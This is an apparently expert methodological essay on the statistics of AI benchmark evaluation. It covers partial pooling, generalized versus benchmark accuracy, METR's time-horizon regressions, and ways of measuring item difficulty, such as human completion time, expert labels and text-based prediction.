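Partial pooling affects AI models much less than footballers. The formula used earlier for players gives the share of an apparent advantage that remains after pooling as information / (information + 1/σ²). Suppose AI models' abilities have a variance (σ²) of 1. An AI model tested on 500 items that contribute 0.15 each on average has information of 75, and one tested on 15 agent tasks that contribute 0.2 each has information of 3.

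| Who | Information | 1/σ² | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model with 500 items | 75 | 1 | 75/76 = 99% |
| AI model with 15 agent tasks | 3 | 1 | 3/4 = 75% |
| Footballer with 100 shots at an xG of 0.10 | 9 | 129 | 9/138 = 6.5% |

The footballer has three times as much information as the AI model with 15 tasks but keeps a share less than a tenth as large. This is because σ is much smaller for footballers than for AI models. Professional players finish almost equally well, whereas AI models of different sizes and ages differ widely in ability. If AI models were as alike as players, the one with 15 tasks would keep only 2%.

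The result therefore depends on which AI models the evaluator compares. Among a few leading systems with similar abilities, σ might be 0.3. The AI model with 15 items would then keep 21% of its apparent advantage, and the one with 500 items would keep 87%. Comparing only a few AI models also gives a poor estimate of σ. Even if an evaluator knew the abilities of five AI models exactly, and their standard deviation was 1, the 95% interval for σ would run from 0.6 to 2.9, and the AI model with 15 items could keep between 52% and 96% of its advantage.

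With so little evidence about σ, the result can depend mostly on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 to compare two AI models on four benchmarks, each with at least 257 items. An evaluator who copied that prior for 15 agent tasks would be assuming that the AI models hardly differ. At a σ of 0.1, the regression would shrink an AI model's apparent advantage to 3% of its original size.

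Agent evaluations also need a term for the scaffold and another for how well each AI model suits each scaffold. Hardy and colleagues include both. They calculate the reliability of each ranking, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences. In the simplest case, this equals the share of an AI model's difference from the average that remains after pooling. On nine agent benchmarks, reliability was at least 0.935 for rankings of model-scaffold combinations, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of AI models alone.

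Adding tasks does little to close that gap. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of an AI model ranking by at most about 0.10. Suppose the match between AI model and scaffold has a variance of 0.5 and the evaluator uses one scaffold. The AI model with 15 tasks then keeps 55% of its apparent advantage, and the one with 500 items keeps 66%. An evaluator should therefore try more scaffolds to learn how well the AI model works in general, but can measure each combination of AI model and scaffold as a unit when choosing a product.

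### Pooling a new AI model with older ones

Pooling every AI model towards a single average assumes they are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results the evaluator has no reason to expect one to do better than another. This is reasonable for 1,699 footballers about whom the analyst knows nothing else, but rarely for AI models, because the evaluator usually knows who made them and when.

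AI models from the same developer also tend to perform alike. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests AI models on programming tasks inside a game engine, analysed 13 models from four families: Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM. Differences between families accounted for 76% of the variance in ability, even in a regression that took no account of families. Chance alone would produce a figure of about 25% for 13 models in four groups. The paper concludes that the 13 are "not independent respondents". They provide less evidence about how AI models in general vary than 13 unrelated models would.

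A new frontier system poses a bigger problem, because pooling pulls its estimate towards older and weaker AI models. Suppose its true ability is 2, where the average is 0 and σ is 1. Its expected estimate is 1.97 with 500 items, but only 1.5 with 15 agent tasks. On an item that an average AI model gets right half the time, the lower estimate would reduce the system's predicted success rate from 88% to 82%. The error is largest where testing is most expensive, and underestimating ability is dangerous if the evaluator wants to know whether the system can do something harmful.

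Evaluators can treat abilities as fixed effects, which removes the pull toward the average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) does this on the grounds that researchers choose AI models deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of them. It still treats the items as random. De Boeck recommends the same combination for measuring individual people, and that combination fitted his questionnaire data best by a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Hardy and colleagues instead treat AI models as draws from a population of frontier systems, because they need the spread of abilities to calculate reliability.

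Alternatively, evaluators can pool within families, as *OpenGameEval* does, by splitting each AI model's ability into its family's average and the model's deviation from that average. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that such information might help predict a model's results before anyone tests it.

The remaining option is to predict ability from release date and pool only what the date leaves unexplained:

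aₘ = c × (release date of AI model m) + remainderₘ

This is the latent regression from the table of explanatory models. De Boeck and colleagues recommend it when a sample mixes groups with different averages, because a single bell curve then fits badly. They used respondents' gender and anger score as covariates.

To compare these options, suppose the new system has results on 15 tasks, its family averages 1.0, and the trend predicts 1.6 for its release date. Suppose also that AI models vary around both their family average and the trend with a width of 0.5. For families, the *OpenGameEval* figure implies about this width if the total variance is 1.

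| Treatment | Pulled towards | Expected estimate if true ability is 2.0 | Expected estimate if true ability is 0.5 | Typical error from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | Nothing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| One average for all | 0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| Family average | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Release-date trend | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.25 |

Pooling by family does not help the strong new model, because the other models in its family are mostly its predecessors. It makes the estimate slightly worse than pooling toward a single average would, because AI models vary less within a family and so the pull is stronger. Pooling toward the trend works better if the new model is strong, but it overestimates a weak one. It is also a poor choice for an evaluator who wants to know whether progress is continuing, because it partly assumes that it is.

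Fixed-effects estimates are right on average but vary the most by chance. The choice of method hardly matters with 500 items, since all four expected estimates are within 0.06 of the truth. With a handful of agent tasks, an evaluator should report the fixed-effects estimate next to a pooled one, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from other AI models.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

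The regression also treats items as random, so it matters what population they come from. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is an AI model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions from which the benchmark is treated as a sample. Evaluators often report the two as a single percentage.

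Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have nearly the same estimate but very different intervals. Suppose an AI model always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 60% with no uncertainty, because rerunning the test would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder.

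Most AI models are less consistent. When the average success rate is 60%, the variance of a single answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose 0.16 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.08 from the model's inconsistency on the same question.

| Standard error with 100 questions | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
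| Generalized accuracy | 4.9 points | 4.1 points |

Repeating the same questions makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise but does little for the estimate of generalized accuracy, which needs new questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is 4.9 points for a single attempt. NIST finds that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy.

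NIST compared the methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of AI models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in general. Mixed-effects regression gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but it makes more assumptions, for example that the question difficulties roughly follow a bell curve. The narrower intervals are valid only if those assumptions hold.

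The regression can also show whether an evaluator needs more questions or more attempts at each question. The AI models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task asks about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their success varied more from question to question. Extra questions would therefore help more on the table task, and extra attempts would help more on the argument task.

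The evaluator calculates generalized accuracy from the regression by averaging the chance of success over the bell curve of difficulties. Using only the average difficulty gives the wrong answer. For example, an AI model with log-odds of 1.5 on the average item has an 82% chance of getting that item right. But if difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5, its accuracy across all items is only about 75%, because hard items lower its chances by more than easy ones raise them. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator averages over the estimated difficulties of the benchmark's own items.

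To compare two AI models, an evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference itself, as with Vardy and Giroud. If both models answer the same questions, the choice of questions adds uncertainty to the difference only when some questions are hard for one model but not the other.

Generalized accuracy also covers a narrower population of items than its name suggests. De Boeck observes that test items, unlike people, usually do not exist before someone "draws" them, so the population is the items their writers would have produced with the same idea in mind. For GPQA-Diamond, that population is more science questions of the same kind. Hardy and colleagues warn that generalizing to new tasks like those in a benchmark does not show that the benchmark represents real-world uses.

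### Small agent evaluations

Agent tasks are expensive, so evaluators often use few of them and repeat each one several times. Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES for such cases, including evaluations with fewer than 20 results. It partially pools data across several levels at once, so an AI model's results on one benchmark help estimate its performance on related ones.

One of its examples uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, with ten attempts per task, and varied the reasoning effort of the first two. They collected 11,650 results. On most tasks, the success rate was either 0% or 100%.

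This pattern is a problem for a standard regression, which treats ten attempts at a task as independent once it has accounted for ability and difficulty. HiBayES uses a beta-binomial regression instead. The usual formula gives an expected success rate, p, for each combination of AI model, task and reasoning effort. The actual rate for that combination then comes from a beta distribution, which can place most of its weight near 0% and 100%:

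actual rate ~ Beta(p × φ, (1 − p) × φ)

The smaller φ is, the more often an AI model gets the same result on every attempt at a task. When φ is 1, ten attempts at one task carry as much information about p as 1.8 independent attempts, because the first result largely predicts the rest. An evaluator who treats all ten as independent would report standard errors less than half the correct size. An item residual corrects part of this error, but it is the same for every AI model, so it cannot represent a task that one AI model always solves and another never does.

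The beta-binomial regression fitted the GAIA results better than the same regression without the beta distribution. It also fitted better than a regression that left out both the beta distribution and reasoning effort. Luettgau and colleagues take this second result as evidence that reasoning effort matters, but either omission could explain the worse fit. The estimated effects of effort are better evidence. They were clearly positive for o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty, and for o1 on the easy and medium tasks but not the hard ones.

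Luettgau and colleagues' rule for deciding whether two AI models are equally good is unsafe for small evaluations. They propose treating two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. With a σ of 1, an AI model tested on 15 items has a 95% interval of about ±1.0 in log-odds, and one tested on 500 items has an interval of about ±0.2. If their estimates differ by 0.7, the narrow interval still lies inside the wide one, so the two would count as equivalent even though one model's estimated odds of success are twice the other's. To claim equivalence, an evaluator should first decide how large a difference would matter and then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction.

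## Choosing measures of item difficulty

Distance and angle are useful measures of the difficulty of a football shot because the ball's position fixes them before the outcome is known, and because they help predict the results of shots outside the data used to fit the regression. Benchmark items have no distance or angle, so an evaluator has to find other covariates with these two properties.

### What a difficulty measure has to do

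An evaluator has to fix an item's difficulty measure before the AI models being compared answer the item. Even if the time a model spends on an item predicts failure well, adjusting for that time could remove some of the ability the evaluator wants to measure, because a more able model may finish the same item sooner. Adjusting a striker's results for how close to the corner each shot went would have the same problem, since placing the shot is part of the striker's skill. For the same reason, an item's failure rate can serve as a measure only if it comes from models other than the one being judged.

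The measure also has to predict failures on new items. With enough covariates, a regression can reproduce the difficulties of any 100 items exactly and still be useless for predicting the difficulty of the next one. The usual metric is R², the share of the variance in difficulty that the predictions account for. On new items, R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every item the average difficulty, and negative for worse predictions.

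A measure needs a high R² to help much. Suppose AI models C and D each answer 15 different items, drawn at random from a benchmark whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.8 in log-odds. The average difficulties of the two sets will typically differ by 0.66 by chance. If the evaluator adjusts with a measure whose R² is 0.37, a typical difference of 0.52 remains. In general, the adjustment multiplies the typical difference by √(1 − R²).

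| R² of the measure | Share of the error that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95% |
| 0.37 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 71% |
| 0.65 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 32% |

### Human completion time

The time that a skilled person needs is one candidate that researchers have studied in particular detail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, bases its "time horizon" on this measure. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI models. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a typical task gets about four attempts. For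 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead.

METR (2026) sets out the regression, which looks like this when time is counted in doublings:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h is the AI model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Like the Rasch model, the formula subtracts difficulty (log₂ t) from ability (log₂ h), but it has no item residual. METR fits h and β separately for each AI model, so it adjusts for difficulty without partial pooling.

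METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope, β, at roughly 0.6. With that slope, an AI model with a two-hour horizon has a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. METR considers human time too weak a predictor to use when more than half of the AI models have a β below 0.25. At 0.25, a task has to be sixteen times as long for the chance of success to fall from 50% to 27%.

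When each AI model has its own slope, improving a model's record can lower its estimated horizon. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the estimated horizon of a strong AI model. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

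METR also tested about a dozen kinds of curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The logistic regression with a single slope for all AI models was the most accurate. This supports the adjust-then-pool design, which also assumes that difficulty has the same effect on every AI model.

Nguyen and Fithian kept the single slope but replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve. One version also added residuals for tasks and task families. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures, again tested on families left out of the fit. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A three-minute task and a half-hour task are about equally hard for AI models, but a five-hour task is much harder.

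This bend matters when AI models attempt tasks of different lengths. Suppose one AI model gets three-minute tasks and another gets half-hour tasks. A straight line with a slope of 0.6 would raise the second model's ability estimate by an extra 2.0 in log-odds to adjust for harder tasks, when the adjustment should be almost zero. However, the bend made little difference to METR's own comparison of abilities. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's plot and found them almost identical to METR's. They attribute this to the line being close enough to correct over the whole range of tasks. METR also aims to give every AI model the same tasks, which leaves little difference in difficulty to adjust for.

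Nguyen and Fithian judge how well human time predicts difficulty by comparing their curve with a line on which human time would explain half the variance. They conclude that human time is a strong predictor across all of METR's tasks but a weak one among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks of similar length can still differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

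Human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because METR averages only the successful attempts, a task that most people fail can look short if the few who finish it are quick. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

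Long tasks are a growing problem because they are expensive to time. By May 2026, METR was warning that its 228 tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that should take people far longer than the original ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that, in principle, difficulty need not keep rising with human time at the same rate, so the old curve may not extend to these tasks.

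The time humans take to complete a task also doesn't predict its difficulty in every field. METR found only a weak relationship on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Labels from question writers and experts

Question writers can add a label such as "easy" or "expert level" while writing a question, with little extra effort. NIST compared such labels on GPQA-Diamond with the difficulties its regression had estimated from the answers of 22 AI models. The labels were "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert". All three groups had nearly the same median difficulty, and the questions labelled "undergrad - hard" varied the most in difficulty. A question's subject was more informative about its difficulty than its label was, since chemistry questions were harder for the AI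 models than physics or biology questions.

NIST suggests that AI models and people may find different questions hard, or that the question writers may have misjudged difficulty even for people. The labels' narrow range may also have contributed, because all three describe hard questions.

Labels with a wider range have not done much better, however. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated item difficulties in six benchmarks from the answers of more than 4,000 AI models on each benchmark. On ARC, a set of school science questions, both school grade and experts' three-point ratings had only weak positive correlations with those estimates.

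The correlation between easily counted features and difficulty varied widely between benchmarks. The number of reasoning steps in the solution had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.08 on MATH, another mathematics benchmark. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Even 0.56, the highest that Kordi and colleagues found, corresponds to an R² of only about 0.3. An evaluator who estimates the weight of such a feature on one benchmark cannot safely use that weight on another.

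### Ratings of what an item demands

A single label combines everything that might make an item hard. ADeLe (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each item on 18 scales, for demands such as attention, particular kinds of reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. An AI model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics, so an evaluator can get them before testing any other model. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict which items each of 15 AI models would get right. On new tasks and benchmarks, these predictions were better than ones based on the items' text alone. But this result does not show how much of the difficulty common to all AI models the ratings explain.

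The choice of scales matters. Kordi and colleagues also tried two older schemes from education on ARC, and both were only weakly related to difficulty for AI models. Bloom's taxonomy classifies the thinking a question requires, from remembering to evaluating, and Depth of Knowledge classifies how deep that thinking must be.

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* uses data to find the relevant demands. The researchers estimated question difficulty from the answers of thousands of AI models, then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of easy and hard questions and asked what made the hard ones hard. A second AI model marked which explanations applied to each question, and the researchers kept those that best predicted difficulty on other questions. The table gives examples, with the average difference in difficulty between questions that match an explanation and those that do not.

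| Questions | Explanation | Share of questions that match | Gap in difficulty (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Intermediate results feed later calculations | 51% | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | The solver has to derive a rate, ratio or percentage | 9% | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | The reference answer is wrong or contradictory | 1% | 3.7 |
| Logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard | The solver has to put five or more things in order | 24% | 1.4 |

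The biggest gap between an item's measured difficulty and its real difficulty occurs when the answer key is wrong. AI models then lose marks for right answers, which makes the item look extremely hard. The evaluator should remove such items instead of adjusting for them.

The researchers also edited questions to test whether these demands cause difficulty. For example, they made a shopping problem harder by adding a fourth kind of clothing. Edits meant to make GSM8K questions harder lowered the average accuracy of 17 AI models from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make questions easier raised it from 26% to 58%. The second result is stronger evidence because memorisation would not explain it. If the models had memorised the published questions, almost any change could lower their scores, but simpler versions raised them.

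### Predicting difficulty from the text

Software can also learn to predict difficulty directly from a question's wording, without anyone naming the demands. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, did this with 172 AI models and 217,268 questions from 22 benchmarks. They put a short description of the benchmark in front of each question and used the language model Llama 3 8B to turn the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content. The predicted difficulty is a weighted sum of those numbers:

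difficulty of item i = w₁e₁ᵢ + w₂e₂ᵢ + … + w₄₀₉₆e₄₀₉₆,ᵢ

The software chooses the weights that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable under the Rasch model, averaging over the abilities the AI models might have. This is Fischer's linear logistic test model with thousands of automatically generated covariates and, as in the original, no item residual. The fitted weights can then be used to predict a new question's difficulty from its text alone.

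Truong and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An ordinary Rasch model, which estimates each item's difficulty from the answers to that item, averaged 0.83 on held-out answers. The text-based version's AUC was close to the ordinary model's on every benchmark, for both training and test data. Its ability estimates also correlated about as closely as the ordinary model's with the AI models' average scores on the full benchmarks.

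These results may overstate how useful text-based prediction is for adjusting scores. AUC depends on how well a regression estimates AI model ability as well as item difficulty, so it can be high even when the difficulty estimates are rough. A predictor trained on all 22 benchmarks can also do well by using differences between benchmarks, which doesn't help an evaluator compare items within one benchmark.

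Good difficulty estimates can correct for an unusually easy or hard set of questions. In another experiment, Truong and colleagues scored an AI model on sets of 100 easy or 100 hard questions. Its Rasch ability stayed close to the value from the full benchmark, whereas its percentage of correct answers often strayed far from it. But the difficulties in this test were estimated from other AI models' answers, not from the text of the questions.

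They also report that Rasch scores predicted an AI model's answers to new questions with an AUC of 0.78, against 0.5 for its average score. This comparison is little help in judging averages, because an average gives every question the same chance of success. It therefore cannot rank one AI model's answers, and its AUC has to be 0.5.

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* gives a more direct test, because it reports R² on new questions within each benchmark. WinoGrande, the third set of questions, asks which person or thing a sentence refers to.

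| Predictor | GSM8K | Logic tasks | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small language model retrained to predict difficulty | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Regression on Qwen3 embeddings | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Regression on the AI-generated explanations | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate, after ten examples | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5's estimate, after ten examples | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

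The predictors did best on the logic tasks, perhaps because these come in six types, including puzzles with three, five or seven objects to put in order. A predictor can do well by recognising the type. On GSM8K, adding the explanations to RoBERTa raised its R² from 0.36 to 0.47, so the explanations and RoBERTa capture partly different information.

All the predictors did poorly on WinoGrande, but human annotators agreed with the estimated difficulties on 73.4% of question pairs, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.45. The researchers treat this as a ceiling. The agreement also shows that the questions' wording contains information about difficulty that none of the predictors captured.

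### Asking an AI model how hard an item is

The last two rows of the table come from AI models that judged difficulty directly, and their results were erratic. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared such judgements with difficulty for students, using 1,443 items from a college-admission test of reading and writing, each classed as easy, medium or hard. At its best setting, GPT-4.1 classified 62% of the test items correctly, compared with about a third for guessing.

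Newer AI models did worse. GPT-5.4 labeled 57% of the hard items easy and 38% medium, and GPT-5 labeled none of them hard. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", meaning that models that solve the items easily cannot identify what makes them hard for students.

Some of this error does not matter in a regression. If a judge rates every item one step too easy, the intercept absorbs the difference. The judge does need to put the items in the right order. GPT-5's rank correlation with the true levels was 0.46, not far below the 0.50 of GPT-4.1 at its default setting. But a judge that rates most items as easy cannot distinguish between them. On a slightly different set of items, telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its rank correlation from 0.38 to 0.50 but slightly lowered GPT-4.1's.

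In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten AI models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high-school exam. The best ratings had a moderate rank correlation with the official difficulties. The models systematically underestimated difficulty, and they did worse on questions with figures or tables.

Such ratings can mislead an evaluator if the judge is wrong about how hard an item is for students, or if students and AI models struggle with different items. The judge should also not be one of the AI models being compared, because it may rate the items it can solve as easy, and its ratings would then partly reflect its own ability.

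### Answers from other AI models

Running the items on other AI models gives the most direct evidence of which items are hard for AI models. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's items into ten groups by estimated difficulty and then tested AI models from the Qwen3 family, which had not contributed to the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest.

With answers from about 100 AI models, each item's estimated difficulty has a standard error of perhaps 0.2 to 0.3. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.8, this error amounts to only 1% to 3% of the variance. No other measure is nearly as precise, but the figure applies only to AI models that resemble those that supplied the answers, because a later generation may fail for different reasons. The measure is also expensive because someone has to run every new item on many AI models, which is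 rarely practical for agent tasks.

Difficulties estimated from AI models' answers have no natural unit, unlike hours of human work. *BRIDGE* (2026) converts these difficulties into human times. By this method, leading AI models released in 2025 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person about 1 to 2.5 hours. These times are inferred from AI models' successes and failures, not measured by timing people.

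### Combining and comparing the measures

An evaluator can enter several measures as covariates and let the item residual correct their prediction. The more AI models have answered the item, the more weight their answers get relative to the covariates. Suppose the covariates leave residuals with a standard deviation of 1.44, as the AI-generated explanations did on GSM8K, and each answer carries information of 0.25. The formula used for players then gives the answers about a third of the weight after one AI model has tried the item, 72% after five and 98% after 100. Covariates are therefore most useful for new or expensive items, which few AI models have attempted.

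| Measure | Cost | Share of difficulty explained | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | High: several skilled people per task | Around half or more on METR's software tasks, little on video tasks | Tasks of the same length can differ greatly for AI models |
| Writers' and experts' labels | Almost none | Very little on GPQA-Diamond and ARC | They describe difficulty for people, and may be wrong even about that |
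| Rated demands | Low: an AI model does the rating | 9% to 58% with AI-generated explanations | The chosen scales may omit what makes the items hard |
| Prediction from the text | Low per item, but training needs many AI models' answers | From nothing to 65% | The software may recognise the type of question and miss differences within it |
| An AI model's judgement | Low | From nothing to 35% | Strong AI models rate most items as easy |
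| Answers from other AI models | High: many runs per item | Nearly all, for similar AI models | Newer AI models may fail on different items, and a wrong answer key looks like difficulty |

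## Handling difficulty that is only partly observed

Every measure of difficulty leaves something out. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* points out that experts choose the covariates in an explanatory regression, so the regression can explain only the difficulty those covariates capture. An evaluator's record of difficulty can fall short in four ways, each needing a different treatment.

| Problem | Example | Treatment |
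|---|---|---|
| The covariates explain only part of difficulty | Of two one-hour tasks, one has confusing instructions | An item residual, estimated from the answers |
| A covariate contains errors | One person's time stands in for the typical time | Measurement-error regression |
| Some items lack a covariate | Nobody finished the task, so it has no human time | Imputation |
| Unrecorded difficulty also decides which AI model gets which item | A tester gives stronger AI models trickier tasks | Shared items, random assignment or a sensitivity analysis |

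More data or a better regression can deal with the problems in the first three rows. Neither is enough when unrecorded difficulty affects which models get which items, and this limits the whole method.

### Combining an item's covariates with its answers

A regression estimates an item's difficulty from two sources, the prediction from its covariates and the answers that AI models gave. The estimate is a weighted average:

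difficulty = W × (difficulty implied by the answers) + (1 − W) × (difficulty predicted by the covariates)

W = information / (information + 1/τ²)

This is the formula used earlier for players, applied to items. The information is the sum of p(1 − p) over the AI models that answered the item, where p is each model's chance of success. When p is near 50%, each answer adds about 0.25 to the information. τ is the standard deviation of the item residuals. Suppose τ² is 1, the covariates predict a difficulty of 0.5, and the answers alone imply 1.7.

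| AI models that have answered | Information | Weight of the answers | Estimated difficulty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 56% | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 5 | 83% | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 25 | 96% | 1.65 | 0.20 |

Answers count for less on very hard or very easy items. If each of 20 AI models has a 5% chance of success, their answers together supply information of 0.95 and get 49% of the weight. Repeated attempts by the same AI model also count for less than answers from different ones. METR typically runs each AI model eight times per task, and Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures. If attempts were independent, METR's single-slope curve would predict about 60%. Nguyen and Fithian's regression accounts for the correlation between attempts with a beta-binomial distribution, as HiBayES does.

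In *Exploiting Auxiliary Information about Items in the Estimation of Rasch Item Difficulty*, Mislevy (1987) applied the formula to a 20-item fractions test taken by 150 school pupils. The covariates recorded which operation an item required and whether the pupil had to find a common denominator or reduce the answer. Including them lowered the standard deviation of the unexplained difficulty from 1.71 to 0.58. One subtraction item's difficulty was −1.05 when estimated from the answers alone and −2.08 when predicted from its covariates. The combined estimate was −1.14, close to the estimate from the answers because 150 pupils supply a lot of information. Adding the covariates moved the estimate away from the test's average of zero, because the regression pulls an item towards items with similar covariates rather than towards the average of all items.

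Large residuals can reveal faulty items. The subtraction item whose difficulty was furthest from its prediction asked for 1/6 − 1/6, which a pupil can answer without knowing fractions. Mislevy removed this item and a similar division item and revised the covariates, which reduced the residual standard deviation to 0.23. The covariates then had about as much weight as the pupils' answers in estimating difficulty, equivalent to testing twice as many pupils. Mislevy warns that this gain is too optimistic because the revisions were based on the same data.

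### Why ignoring the residual shrinks the gaps

As De Boeck noted, leaving out the item residuals makes the gaps between AI models look too small. This happens even if the evaluator assigns items at random. Suppose AI model C has an ability of 0.5 and AI model D has an ability of −0.5, so the true gap is 1.0. The items have an average difficulty of zero and a residual standard deviation of 1.5.

On an item of average difficulty, C succeeds 62% of the time and D 38%. On an item with a residual of 3, their chances are 8% and 3%, so the same gap in ability makes a difference of only five percentage points. Averaged over all items, C gets 59% right and D 41%. Both rates are correct, but their log-odds differ by only 0.71. A regression without residuals treats these rates as if they came from items of a single difficulty, so it underestimates the gap in ability.

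A common approximation is:

apparent gap ≈ true gap / √(1 + 0.346 × τ²)

With τ at 1.5, the approximation gives 0.75, a little above the 0.71 from direct calculation. It goes back to a 1988 paper by Zeger and colleagues. Bolker's *estimation of intercept in binomial glmer* gives the constant 0.346 as the square of 16√3/(15π).

The square root comes from averaging curves that have the same slope but different positions. Mislevy, Sheehan and Wingersky (1992), in *How to Equate Tests with Little or No Data*, derive it for a curve based on the normal distribution, which is close in shape to the logistic curve. If each item's curve has a slope of 1 and the difficulties have a standard deviation of τ, the average curve has a slope of exactly 1/√(1 + τ²). The constant 0.346 adapts this to log-odds.

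The shrinkage does not change the order of AI models that are tested on items of the same average difficulty, but it makes gaps from different benchmarks hard to compare. Two AI models with a true gap of 1.0 would appear about 0.96 apart on a benchmark with a τ of 0.5 and about 0.75 apart on one with a τ of 1.5. Football regressions have the same problem and cannot correct it, because they cannot include a residual for each shot.

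For the same reason, an AI model's chance of success on a typical task differs from its success rate across all tasks, as with generalized accuracy. With a τ of 1.5, a model that succeeds on 80% of all tasks has an 87% chance of success on a typical task.

### Shared items and separate items

When two AI models answer the same items, each item's residual affects both of them, so it largely cancels in the comparison. When they answer separate sets, one may get the harder set by chance. If each set has n items, the standard error of the ability gap cannot fall below:

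τ × √(2/n)

With a τ of 1.5 and 50 items in each set, this minimum is 0.30, and luck in individual answers adds to it. The table assumes two AI models of about average ability, independent attempts, and the same residuals for both models.

| Attempts at each item | Standard error, same 50 items | Standard error, two sets of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

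Sharing the items helps only a little with one attempt per item, because most of the uncertainty is luck, but it halves the standard error with ten attempts. An evaluator using separate sets needs 450 items in each to reduce the minimum to 0.10.

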